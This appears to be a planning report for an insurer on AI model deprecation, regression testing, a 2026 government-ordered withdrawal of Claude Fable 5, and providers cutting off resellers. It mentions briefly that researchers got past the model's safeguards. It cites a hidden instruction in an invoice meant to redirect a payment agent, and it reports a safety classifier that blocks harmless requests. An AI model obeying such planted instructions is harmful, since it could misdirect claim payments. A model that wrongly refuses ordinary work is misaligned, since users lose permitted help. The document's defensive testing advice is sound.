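A customer can request a model by a pinned name, which refers to one fixed version, or by an alias, which the provider can point at a newer version. A pinned model should behave the same until its shutdown date, when it stops being available. An alias continues to work after that, but the behaviour behind it may change on a day the provider chooses. Google's `gemini-flash-latest` moved to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May.

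The name alone does not always show which kind it is. `claude-sonnet-4-5` has no date and looks like an alias, but Anthropic retired it together with the dated version on 30 November 2026. Google now redirects requests for some retired models, so even a request with an exact name may be answered by another model. The insurer should log which model answered each request wherever the provider reports it.

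Azure lets customers choose how standard deployments are upgraded. A deployment can upgrade as soon as Microsoft sets a new default version, upgrade only when the current one retires, or never upgrade automatically, in which case it stops working at retirement. The insurer might accept an automatic upgrade for claim summaries, which a handler reads anyway, but the payment agent should stop. Customers can't always test a replacement in the same deployment type beforehand. When Microsoft upgraded two versions of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 on 31 March 2026, GPT-5.1 had not been available in that deployment type before, so customers could have tested it only in another type.

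### How much behaviour changes between versions

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), the best-known early study, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first draft, accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of generated programs that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less intelligent.

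The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to both measurements. Every number in the first test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the test had detected a change in the model's usual answer, not a loss of skill. The June version had also begun to put formatting marks around its code, which the second test counted as errors. The objections are right about ability, but a customer's software that ran the code exactly as it arrived would still have broken in June.

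Xu and Wu (2026) used a much stronger design in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*. They put 900 public test questions on mathematics, instruction-following, science and other subjects to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, changing only the model's name. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its pass rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. When they randomly shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, at least 95% of the shuffles produced no false changes.

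From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, average scores rose on all three sets of questions, but results got reliably worse on between 5% and 8.3% of the questions in each set. In the move to GPT-5.6 Sol, the average in mathematics fell by 4.1 points, while results improved on 9% of the questions. The tests were deliberately chosen so that the models were neither always right nor always wrong. An insurer with easier tasks should therefore expect smaller shifts, though an average can hide losses on any set of tasks.

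Instruction-following fell by 3.9 points between GPT-5.5 and Sol under strict scoring. When Xu and Wu used a looser rule that allowed small differences in format, the fall shrank to 0.04 points. The new model did the task about as well but formatted its answers differently, much as GPT-4 had in 2023.

### Moving the work to a new model

Prompts are the first thing to check, because staff have usually spent months adjusting them to the old model. Ted Sanders of OpenAI said it was impossible to prevent every regression, especially where developers had tuned prompts "to the quirks of the older model" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) took seven prompts, each optimised by software for a different model, and tested each one unchanged on seven other models. Chess-puzzle scores rose in 31 of the 49 pairings and fell in 16. The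 prompt that had helped its own model most lowered the scores of five others.

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), a similar experiment with shortened prompts, found large differences depending on which model the prompts were shortened for. Prompts shortened for Google's small Gemma 2 model kept an average of 96.7% accuracy on five other models, while those shortened for some other models worked poorly elsewhere. Neither study used anything like an insurance claim, but the results suggest starting with the old prompt, which will often work, and keeping separate prompts for the primary and backup models if it doesn't.

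A replacement model may also handle request settings and tool calls differently. Newer Claude models return an error if a request sets the temperature, which controls how much answers vary, to anything but the default. Changing only the model's name can therefore stop an application. A tool call is a structured message in which the model names an action and supplies its details, and software then carries the action out. In September 2026 Google replaced a coding agent and shut the old one down 18 days later. The old agent's tool for creating files was called `write_file`, while the new agent uses `write_to_file` and different names for the details. If the insurer blocks a dangerous tool by name, a rename like this could let the tool through, so every permission rule needs another test.

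Software that reads the model's answers needs the same attention. If the payment system accepts only a bare number and the new model writes "£480, including VAT", the claim may fail even though the model read the bill correctly. This is rarely a reason to reject the model, because the program can be changed to check the format and ask again, or to use a provider's feature for structured output.

A refusal, however, can pass every technical check. The server returns a successful response that contains an apology, so failover does not start. Photographs of injuries or a claim about a suspected arson might trigger a refusal. The insurer should test the new model on legitimate but unpleasant claims, and also on requests that the old model rightly refused, such as an instruction hidden in an invoice to change the payee.

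A long file that only just fitted within the old model's context limit may not fit within the new one's, even if the two stated limits are equal. The context limit is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, counted in tokens, which are short pieces of words, and models divide text into tokens differently. Answers can also take more tokens with the new model. When Google was moving customers from Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, it warned them that the newer model may use more tokens to reason about complex tasks, and told them to review output limits and timeouts.

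### Fine-tuned models and search indexes

Fine-tuning means training a provider's base model further on a customer's own examples. The customer normally cannot download the resulting model or transfer the changes to another base model. OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned model on the same day as its base model. The company is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers will be unable to start new training there. Microsoft, by contrast, plans to run fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 on Azure until October 2027, a year after the retirement date it listed for the original.

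If the insurer kept its training examples, it can train another model on them or put a few of the best into a prompt. In Kim's data, the typical migration added 693 lines of code for a fine-tuned application, 63 for an agent and six for an application that only sent prompts, though the fine-tuned group had only 62 cases.

Search causes a different problem. Many applications find relevant documents with an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The insurer converts its policy documents once and stores the lists in an index. When a handler asks a question, the same model converts the question, and the software looks for the documents with the most similar lists.

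Two embedding models generally convert text into lists of numbers that cannot be compared with each other, even if the lists are the same length. When the old model shuts down, the stored index remains, but nobody can convert a new question to search it. The insurer has to convert every document again with the new model. At 1,000 documents a minute, two million documents would take about 33 hours, not including testing. The insurer should build the new index alongside the old one and compare their search results while the old model is still available.

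Google gave six weeks' notice before it shut down `text-embedding-004` in the Gemini API on 14 January 2026. Google Cloud listed the same model until April 2027, which gave its customers more than a year longer. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini Embedding 2 with the final version in November 2026, customers did not have to recompute their stored embeddings, because the two versions were compatible. It is worth getting written confirmation of compatibility before skipping that step.

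### Building a regression test set

The claims desk's regression test set should hold closed claims in roughly the proportions in which they arrive, with extra cases for rare but costly mistakes. The insurer should run the old model on the set while it still can, because after the shutdown it can't find out how that model would have handled a new test case. The insurer should also keep the tests and prompts on its own systems. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for both the company's evaluation platform and its stored prompts. Few developers seem to test at all, as only 4.5% of the changes in Kim's study mentioned an evaluation or regression suite.

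Testing only the claims most likely to go wrong would take less work, but nobody has a dependable way to identify them. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six version changes on six benchmarks. The new model's confidence best predicted regressions on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparisons between the two versions worked better for code and harder mathematics.

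One answer per task is also weak evidence, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Xu and Wu cite an earlier study of smaller models in which single answers missed 42% of the questions that had really changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that had not. For the most important claims, the insurer should run each model several times and set a pass mark, such as nine correct answers out of ten.

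### A paired test, worked through

Suppose the insurer gives 500 claims to both models. The old model passes 460 and the new one 450, or 92% and 90%. Because both models handled the same claims, the comparison can be made claim by claim:

| | New model passes | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 430 | 30 |
| Old model fails | 20 | 20 |

The 450 claims on which the models agree give no information about which is better. If the models were equally good, the other 50 should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they are from an even split. With *b* for the claims that only the old model passes and *c* for those that only the new one passes, the statistic is:

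(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 20)² / (30 + 20) = 2.0

If two models are equally good, chance alone produces a value above 3.84, the usual threshold, about 5% of the time. It produces 2.0 or more about 16% of the time, so the drop could well be chance.

Now suppose the insurer tests 2,000 claims and finds the same proportions, with 120 passed only by the old model and 80 only by the new:

(120 − 80)² / (120 + 80) = 8.0

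If the two models were equally good, a difference this large would appear in only about one in 200 tests. The drop is still two percentage points, but chance is now an unlikely explanation. This holds only if the claims are separate cases. Running 500 claims four times each does not produce 2,000 separate cases, and hundreds of near-identical claims from one storm are not separate cases either.

The smaller test does not prove that the models are equal, because its 95% confidence interval (the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data) runs from a loss of about 4.8 points to a gain of 0.8. With 2,000 claims, the range narrows to a loss of 0.6 to 3.4 points. An insurer that had decided beforehand to tolerate a loss of up to five points could accept the new model after either test. One that could tolerate only half a point should reject it after the larger test, or improve the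 prompt and test again on fresh claims.

Someone also has to read the 30 claims that only the old model passed. Perhaps 28 are clumsy summaries that a handler will correct. But if the new model's errors on the other two would send money to the wrong account, the insurer should keep it away from payments, whatever the statistic is.

The old model is a useful fallback for as long as it runs, but going back to it can also introduce errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models as judges of search results and found that moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 caused a 6.7% regression with one standard prompt. Moving back lost 21.8% of the judgements that the newer model had got right. With 60 days' notice, the insurer might aim to finish testing by day 30 and move all claims by day 40. That would leave nearly three weeks of live work to find any serious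 fault before the old model is withdrawn.

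## A model withdrawn overnight by government order: Claude Fable 5, June 2026

A government order can remove a model much faster than a provider's retirement schedule does. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model, for all customers after the US government restricted who could use it. The model had been released three days earlier and stayed unavailable for nearly three weeks.

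### From launch to return

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It had to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, whether they were inside or outside the United States.

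Customers had little time to react. Willison (2026) noted at 9:01 p.m., after the announcement, that Fable 5 still worked. Willison then ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The model answered the 9:57 p.m. greeting, but the next one failed.

On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 in its own products from 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Some web pages wrongly date the return to 18 June.

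### How an order about foreign nationals stopped everyone

The order came in a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* explains that giving a foreign national access inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to give access to a Canadian engineer in Boston, just as it did for one in Toronto. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic gave access without a licence, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

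The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Checking was even harder for business customers. When the insurer's gateway sends a request, the provider can see which company's key it carries, but not which claims handler will read the answer or that person's nationality. Excluding everyone was therefore the only quick way to be sure of excluding every foreign national.

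In the partial return on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of organisations and their foreign employees, so nobody had to sort staff by citizenship. The list covered more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The partial return did not help a British insurer that used Fable 5.

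Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had the power to do this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, in which the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* bases its argument on the fact that users receive the model's answers but never its parameters. The government could reply that access leaks the technology because rivals can train their own models on those answers. The essay considers this reply weak because the export rules do not count merely potential access as a release.

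These objections may be right, but raising them could not have kept a claims desk running. Legion, a US legal software company, sued on 23 June, eleven days after the shutdown. The Commerce Department itself withdrew the controls a week later.

### The government's concern and Anthropic's objection

The government acted after Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials feared that a public product now gave anyone access to Mythos 5's ability to find and exploit software flaws. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which would take weeks (*Scoop*, 2026).

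Officials also said they had first asked Anthropic to hold the models back and that the company had not taken them seriously. A source close to Anthropic disputes this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. According to the source, officials on the first call gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down but no details of the threat. The source also said the company never refused to fix anything.

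Anthropic replied that the method had uncovered only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law, but argued that the standard applied here would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. In later tests, it found that eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report.

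If those tests are sound, the shutdown removed little that an attacker could not get elsewhere. But they cover only what Amazon reported, and officials may have worried about what people would find next. Lutnick gave no reasons in the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Outside specialists mostly sided with Anthropic. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 security leaders asked the government to reverse the order because it took a tool away from defenders. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, agreed with the administration.

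Planners have to allow for a repeat, regardless of who was right. Kessler said that such letters do not need the multi-department review that licence applications go through, and that developers now know the bureau has such "tools at our disposal". Because one department can send a letter alone and in private, customers get no early warning.

### How the shutdown reached customers

Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions, and AWS posted a notice at 9:26 p.m. Eastern time, which IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserves. GitHub (2026) suspended the model across its Copilot coding tools the same day. Gateways could only notify their customers. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* said the company did not know "if or when" the model would return, and Netlify added a warning to *Claude Fable 5 now available in AI Gateway* (2026) that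 requests would fail until the model returned.

The first entry on many fallback lists is the same model in another region or through another reseller. This protects against an outage, but when the provider withdraws the model, it becomes unavailable in every region and through every reseller at once.

Willison's script received a 404 ("not found") error and a message recommending Claude Opus 4.8. A person can follow that advice, but a failover rule that counts only codes in the 500s would have kept sending claims to Fable 5.

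GitLab's *2026-06-13* (2026) is a public record of how the company, which hosts software projects, responded. Its chat tool still listed Fable 5, so users who chose the model got an error, and these failures raised error rates in the services behind the chat. Engineers removed the model from the tool and from GitLab's gateway. Users then had to pick another model by hand, which works when a person is using the chat but not for a payment agent running overnight with nobody there to choose.

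Companies also had to find out where they used the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised clients to check aliases, routing rules and fallback settings as well as direct connections. An application set to adopt the newest model automatically could have switched to Fable 5 on 9 June without anyone deciding to switch. The firm also recommended recording when access stopped and which substitute took over. An insurer would need that record if a customer later disputed a claim from those weeks.

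Legion described the most serious harm. It employs developers in Canada and said it had "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It called the damage "existential". As a litigant, Legion had reason to stress the harm, and the model had been on the market for only three days, but a small company racing competitors may well have rebuilt its plans around it. In its complaint, Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The contract did not keep the model available, because Anthropic was obeying a government order.

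Forrester's *Total Recall* points out that most large companies suffered little disruption because they had not yet built much on the model. The same order against a model in use for a year would have done far more damage, so June 2026 was only a mild test of any fallback.

### Going back to Opus 4.8

Opus 4.8 was the obvious substitute for most customers, and it stayed available throughout. An insurer could reach it with the same keys, under the same contract and often with prompts it had used until the week before. Microsoft widened access to other Claude models on 29 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026).

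The research firm Gartner advises against relying on an earlier model from the same provider. Its *First Take* argues that such a model is "rarely sufficient to sustain critical workflows" because companies combine different models to get particular results. That seems too strong for June 2026. Critical work that ran well on Opus 4.8 on 8 June could run on it again on 13 June if the insurer had kept its old prompts and settings.

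Gartner's argument gets stronger with time. After a year, a company may have given the newer model work that the older one never did, such as reading a whole claim history at once, and cut the staff who used to do it. The provider may also have retired the older model by then. A sensible precaution is to run the regression test set on the fallback every few months and record which tasks it cannot do, so that handlers know which ones they would have to take back.

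An order can also cover more than one model. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier in 2026 affected all of the company's models, so falling back to an older Claude model would not have helped.

### Moving to another US provider

A second provider covers that risk, and many companies already have one. eWeek's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race* reports a survey of chief information officers in which 81% of enterprises used three or more model families. That figure includes models they were only testing, which are far from ready to take over at short notice.

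OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was available during the shutdown. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as threats because none exceeded the level of Mythos, but that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, then released them more widely in July, as described in *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

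Holding back a new model did not interrupt the work of OpenAI's existing customers. Still, the US government has authority over both companies' newest models and could apply the same reasoning to both. For a British insurer, whose staff are almost all foreign nationals under US rules, the two providers therefore share a cause of failure, as they would if they ran in the same cloud region. A second US provider protects the insurer against an order aimed at one company, but not against a decision to keep all the strongest US models in the country.

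### Keeping an open-weight model in reserve

Such a decision cannot withdraw an open-weight model that runs on the insurer's own machines, though the insurer's own government could still forbid its use. Interest in open-weight models rose quickly after the order. Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that shares in Knowledge Atlas, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, gained over 30% on the Monday after it released GLM-5.2. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, counted three capable open-weight releases in about ten days.

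The loss of quality was moderate. Gordon put DeepSeek's V4 at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, released in February and March, and DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the best models. If the claims desk was satisfied with Opus 4.6 in the spring, a similar model might well be good enough in an emergency, provided it passed a test on the insurer's own claims.

Price comparisons can mislead here. Gordon gives $3.48 for a million tokens of output from DeepSeek's V4 Pro, against $50 for Fable 5. The lower figure is what DeepSeek charges to run the model, so a customer who pays it depends on a provider again. A reserve on the insurer's own hardware costs money every day, whether or not anyone uses it.

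Suppose 100 handlers settle 60 claims each in a ten-hour day, and the model writes 2,000 tokens per claim:

100 × 60 × 2,000 = 12 million tokens a day, or about 333 a second

If the busiest hour runs at three times the average, the insurer needs about 1,000 tokens a second. If each server can handle 500 tokens a second on its documents, the insurer needs two servers, plus a third in case one breaks. At an assumed $500 a day per server, the three would cost $1,500 a day, while the same output from Fable 5 would cost $600. A reserve for only the most urgent fifth of claims needs 200 tokens a second at the peak, so one server and a spare would be enough, at $1,000 a day. The cost falls by less than the workload because the spare costs as much as the server it backs up.

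The servers also need enough memory to hold the model. A model with 700 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 700 gigabytes for the parameters alone, so it needs several GPUs working together. Renting them only when an order arrives would be cheaper, but other companies may want the same machines that week. Renting from a US cloud company would also leave the insurer partly dependent on US law, which it was trying to avoid.

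A lawyer should review the licence before the emergency. Some open-weight licences permit almost any use, while others restrict commercial use or particular activities, and the terms can change between versions. The insurer should store the licence text with the parameters as proof of the terms it accepted. It should also check whether its customers or regulators object to a model from a particular country.

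The insurer also becomes responsible for security. Its staff have to confirm that the downloaded files are the ones the developer published, keep the software that runs the model up to date, and control who can send the model requests. They no longer have the provider's filters or abuse monitoring. A weaker model may be easier to fool with an instruction hidden in a plumber's bill, and flaws planted during training are hard to find. For these reasons, the reserve model could prepare files for handlers but should have no bank credential.

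How far each fallback helps depends on the scope of the order:

| What the order covers | Older model, same provider | Another US provider | Open-weight copy on own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named models only, as in June 2026 | Works | Works | Works, at lower quality |
| Everything from one provider | Fails | Works | Works, at lower quality |
| The strongest US models, for all foreign users | Works if below the threshold | Works if below the threshold | Works, at lower quality |

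In June, Opus 4.8 was the right first choice for the insurer, and a second provider was the right next choice. The open-weight reserve is worth paying for only if some work must continue through the wider orders, such as payments to families without a home. An organisation with few such tasks may do better spending the money on extra handlers and a good manual procedure.

### Testing a restored model again

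When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the underlying model was the same, as Zheng (2026) told Vercel's customers in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*. Anthropic had added a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. The classifier stops the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When this happens, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8.

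A customer who had tested Fable 5 on 10 June would therefore have been wrong to rely on the result in July, although the model's name had not changed. Anthropic did not publish the new false alarm rate. At launch, it had said that requests were flagged in under 5% of sessions, according to LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support*. After the model returned, some users complained that it also blocked basic biology questions.

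Automatic failover makes this change easy to miss. A circuit breaker that kept trying Fable 5 throughout June would have received a response on 1 July and moved the claims back within minutes, before anyone had tested the model. After a withdrawal, unlike after an outage, the gateway should keep the old primary model blocked until a named person approves its return.

That person first checks whether the model can be reached by the route the insurer uses. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes such a check on AWS's model rental service on 1 July. Anthropic had promised to restore the cloud resellers "as quickly as possible", and a US route already worked. A global route returned errors, and the model was unavailable through a third connection method in all five regions tried. AWS now listed the model in five regions, up from two in June, but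 Stockholm, one of the original two, was no longer listed.

The next check is for refusals, which Bedrock returns as successful responses with a field that marks them. AWS's *Model card Anthropic Claude Fable 5* states that refusals are much more frequent than with earlier Claude models and that customers' software should treat them as a normal outcome. A refusal can also come partway through an answer, so the claims application must discard the unfinished text and send the whole request to another model. Zheng recommended setting an ordered list of fallback models for this.

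Average quality will hardly show the problem. Suppose Fable 5 handles 94% of claims correctly and Opus 4.8 handles 90%. If Opus 4.8 answers a tenth of them, the overall figure falls only to 93.6%:

0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 90% = 93.6%

The flagged claims are unlikely to be a random tenth, however. An insurer that covers businesses against hacking receives claims full of descriptions of attacks, and the classifier might stop a large share of those while passing every claim for a burst pipe. The insurer should therefore report test refusals separately for each type of claim. If 300 claims of one type produce no refusals, the true rate for that type is probably below 1%, by the statistical rule of dividing three by the number of trials. With only 30 claims and no refusals, the rate could be nearly 10%.

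Agents need a stricter test because they make many requests per task. If each request has a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, an agent that makes 40 requests will hit at least one in about a third of its tasks:

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

The insurer then has to check what happens when Opus 4.8 takes over halfway through a task. Opus 4.8 might repeat a step that Fable 5 had already finished, and if that step was a payment, the insurer could pay twice.

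The terms of use also need rechecking. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from Fable 5 for up to 30 days to detect misuse, while GitHub offered its other Claude models with no retention. This rule has applied since the launch, but a company that rushed to adopt the model in June may not have checked whether its customers' medical details could be stored this way. Anthropic also initially limited subscribers to spending half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and planned to charge separately for it afterwards.

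Some of these conditions have remained since the emergency ended. When Fable 5.1 arrived in September, AWS (2026) announced it as a "Covered Model", a class with extra rules on data retention, safety review and access that apply wherever a customer buys it. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, Bedrock now discounts some retries when Fable 5.1 refuses a request and the customer sends it to Opus 5 or Opus 4.8. An insurer that uses these models should keep the second model tested and running continuously, because it will handle some claims even when Fable 5.1 is available.

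## A provider that ends the contract: Windsurf in 2025 and Cursor in 2026

A provider can also withdraw its models from one customer while still selling them to everyone else. This happened to Windsurf and threatened Cursor, two AI coding tools, because of who was acquiring them. Both tools resold access to several providers' models as part of a subscription, so their customers depended on contracts they had never signed or seen.

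### Windsurf, June 2025

In early June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, Anthropic cut off nearly all of the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to its announcement, *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which now appears under Cognition's name because Windsurf later changed hands. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote of "less than five days of notice", according to The Mainstream's *Windsurf CEO Blasts Anthropic for Cutting Claude 3 Access* (2025).

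Windsurf could still buy some Claude capacity from other companies that run the models, but at first not enough for all its users. It removed Claude from free and trial accounts unless users supplied their own Anthropic key, and it cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to help them through the shortage. Mohan soon wrote that the company believed it had found enough capacity for the near term. Resellers could help, unlike in the Fable 5 shutdown a year later, because Windsurf was the only customer Anthropic had stopped supplying.

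Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed that OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf was the main reason for cutting its access to Claude. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), he said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and that Anthropic was also short of computing power. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) pointed out that, as far as anyone outside knew, Windsurf was still an independent company. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity.

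OpenAI never completed the purchase. Cognition, another maker of coding tools, bought Windsurf in July, and by 16 July all paying users had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4. The timing fits Kaplan's explanation, since OpenAI was no longer the buyer.

### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI

Two weeks later, on 29 July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's own access to the Claude API, and the news came out on 1 August, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model*. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with OpenAI's models on coding, creative writing and safety. Anthropic also objected that OpenAI's technical staff were using Anthropic's coding tools. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models is standard in the industry and that Anthropic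 could still use OpenAI's API.

OpenAI did not need Claude to run its products, so it lost little. The ban on building competing models could matter more to a company that keeps an open-weight model in reserve. If the insurer trains its reserve model on thousands of claim summaries that Claude wrote, Anthropic might object. Anthropic probably would not object if the model only prepares files for the insurer's own staff, but the insurer should get written confirmation before training starts.

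### Cursor, from the purchase to the new agreement

SpaceX's interest in Cursor had been public for four months before OpenAI acted. By 22 April 2026, SpaceX had the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). SpaceX had merged in February with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models and competes with OpenAI. When the companies agreed to the purchase in June, SpaceX said it had been training a model with Cursor for several months (Fortune, 2026). The purchase closed on 14 August.

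On 28 August OpenAI notified SpaceX that it would wind down its contract with Cursor, and proposed 12 November, 76 days later, as the last day. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. Its reasons were that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

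The admission concerned distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. According to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), Cursor worried OpenAI because it produces a large stream of OpenAI answers to difficult programming tasks, which its new owner could use to train Grok. Nobody had accused Cursor itself of distillation. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, because it sells a competing coding tool, Codex, which IDC expected to gain from the cut-off. Both motives may have been real, but a customer reading the notice could not tell which mattered more or what would make OpenAI change its mind.

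OpenAI could end its contract with Cursor under a change-of-control clause, which lets one party cancel when the other gets a new owner. The clause gave OpenAI only a limited time after the purchase to cancel. That may be why it gave notice within two weeks, since it could have lost the right by waiting to see how SpaceX behaved. OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract provided for. Until the cut-off, it would keep supplying the models Cursor already had but would not add new ones, such as Astra, OpenAI's next major model.

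Shah and Kalia reported in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that Musk replied "I couldn't care less", while Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder and chief executive, said the company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter. Within hours Anthropic said it would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. According to *When Your AI Provider Says No*, by the software consultancy OmbuLabs, Truell also wrote that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business", and put OpenAI's share of Cursor's traffic at about 5%.

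The cut-off never took place. On 12 November OpenAI temporarily extended access to its existing models while talks continued, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Reverses Course and Keeps Its Models in SpaceX's Grok Build*. At the end of the month SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build. On 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement that brought the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, to Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the agreement has stronger protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. OpenAI credited "important technical progress" without describing it, and neither company disclosed the financial terms. SpaceX said it was committed to offering a variety of other companies' models.

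The refusal to supply new models did take effect, though. For 96 days, Cursor could not add OpenAI's new models to its subscriptions.

| | Windsurf, 2025 | Cursor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| State of the purchase | Reported, not confirmed | Complete |
| Notice | Less than five days | 76 days |
| What the tool lost | Most direct Claude capacity | New OpenAI models, for 96 days |
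| How it ended | Another buyer; direct access to Claude Sonnet 4 about six weeks later | New agreement after a last-minute extension |

### What determined the exposure

Truell had a reason to make OpenAI's share sound small. Even if the 5% figure is right, the effect of a cut-off depends on how those requests are spread among developers. It would be a nuisance if every developer sent one request in twenty to OpenAI, but if one developer in twenty sent every request there, those developers would lose the model they use for all their work. An insurer measuring its own exposure should count the tasks that would stop as well as the share of requests. Windsurf published no comparable figure, but it recommended Claude to its users and could not at first meet their demand without Anthropic.

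Most of Cursor's customers had already chosen Claude, Gemini or Grok from the same menu. OmbuLabs observes that Cursor offered several models because users wanted a choice, not as planned protection, and that many users happened to prefer Claude. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) adds that the purchase had made OpenAI easier to replace, because Cursor now belonged to a company with its own models.

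Without OpenAI, Cursor would have depended more on Anthropic, which had cut off Windsurf in similar circumstances. IDC suggests that Anthropic treated Cursor differently because Anthropic gets computing power from SpaceX. This inference is plausible, and if it is correct, the reliability of a backup can depend on a business relationship that doesn't involve the customer.

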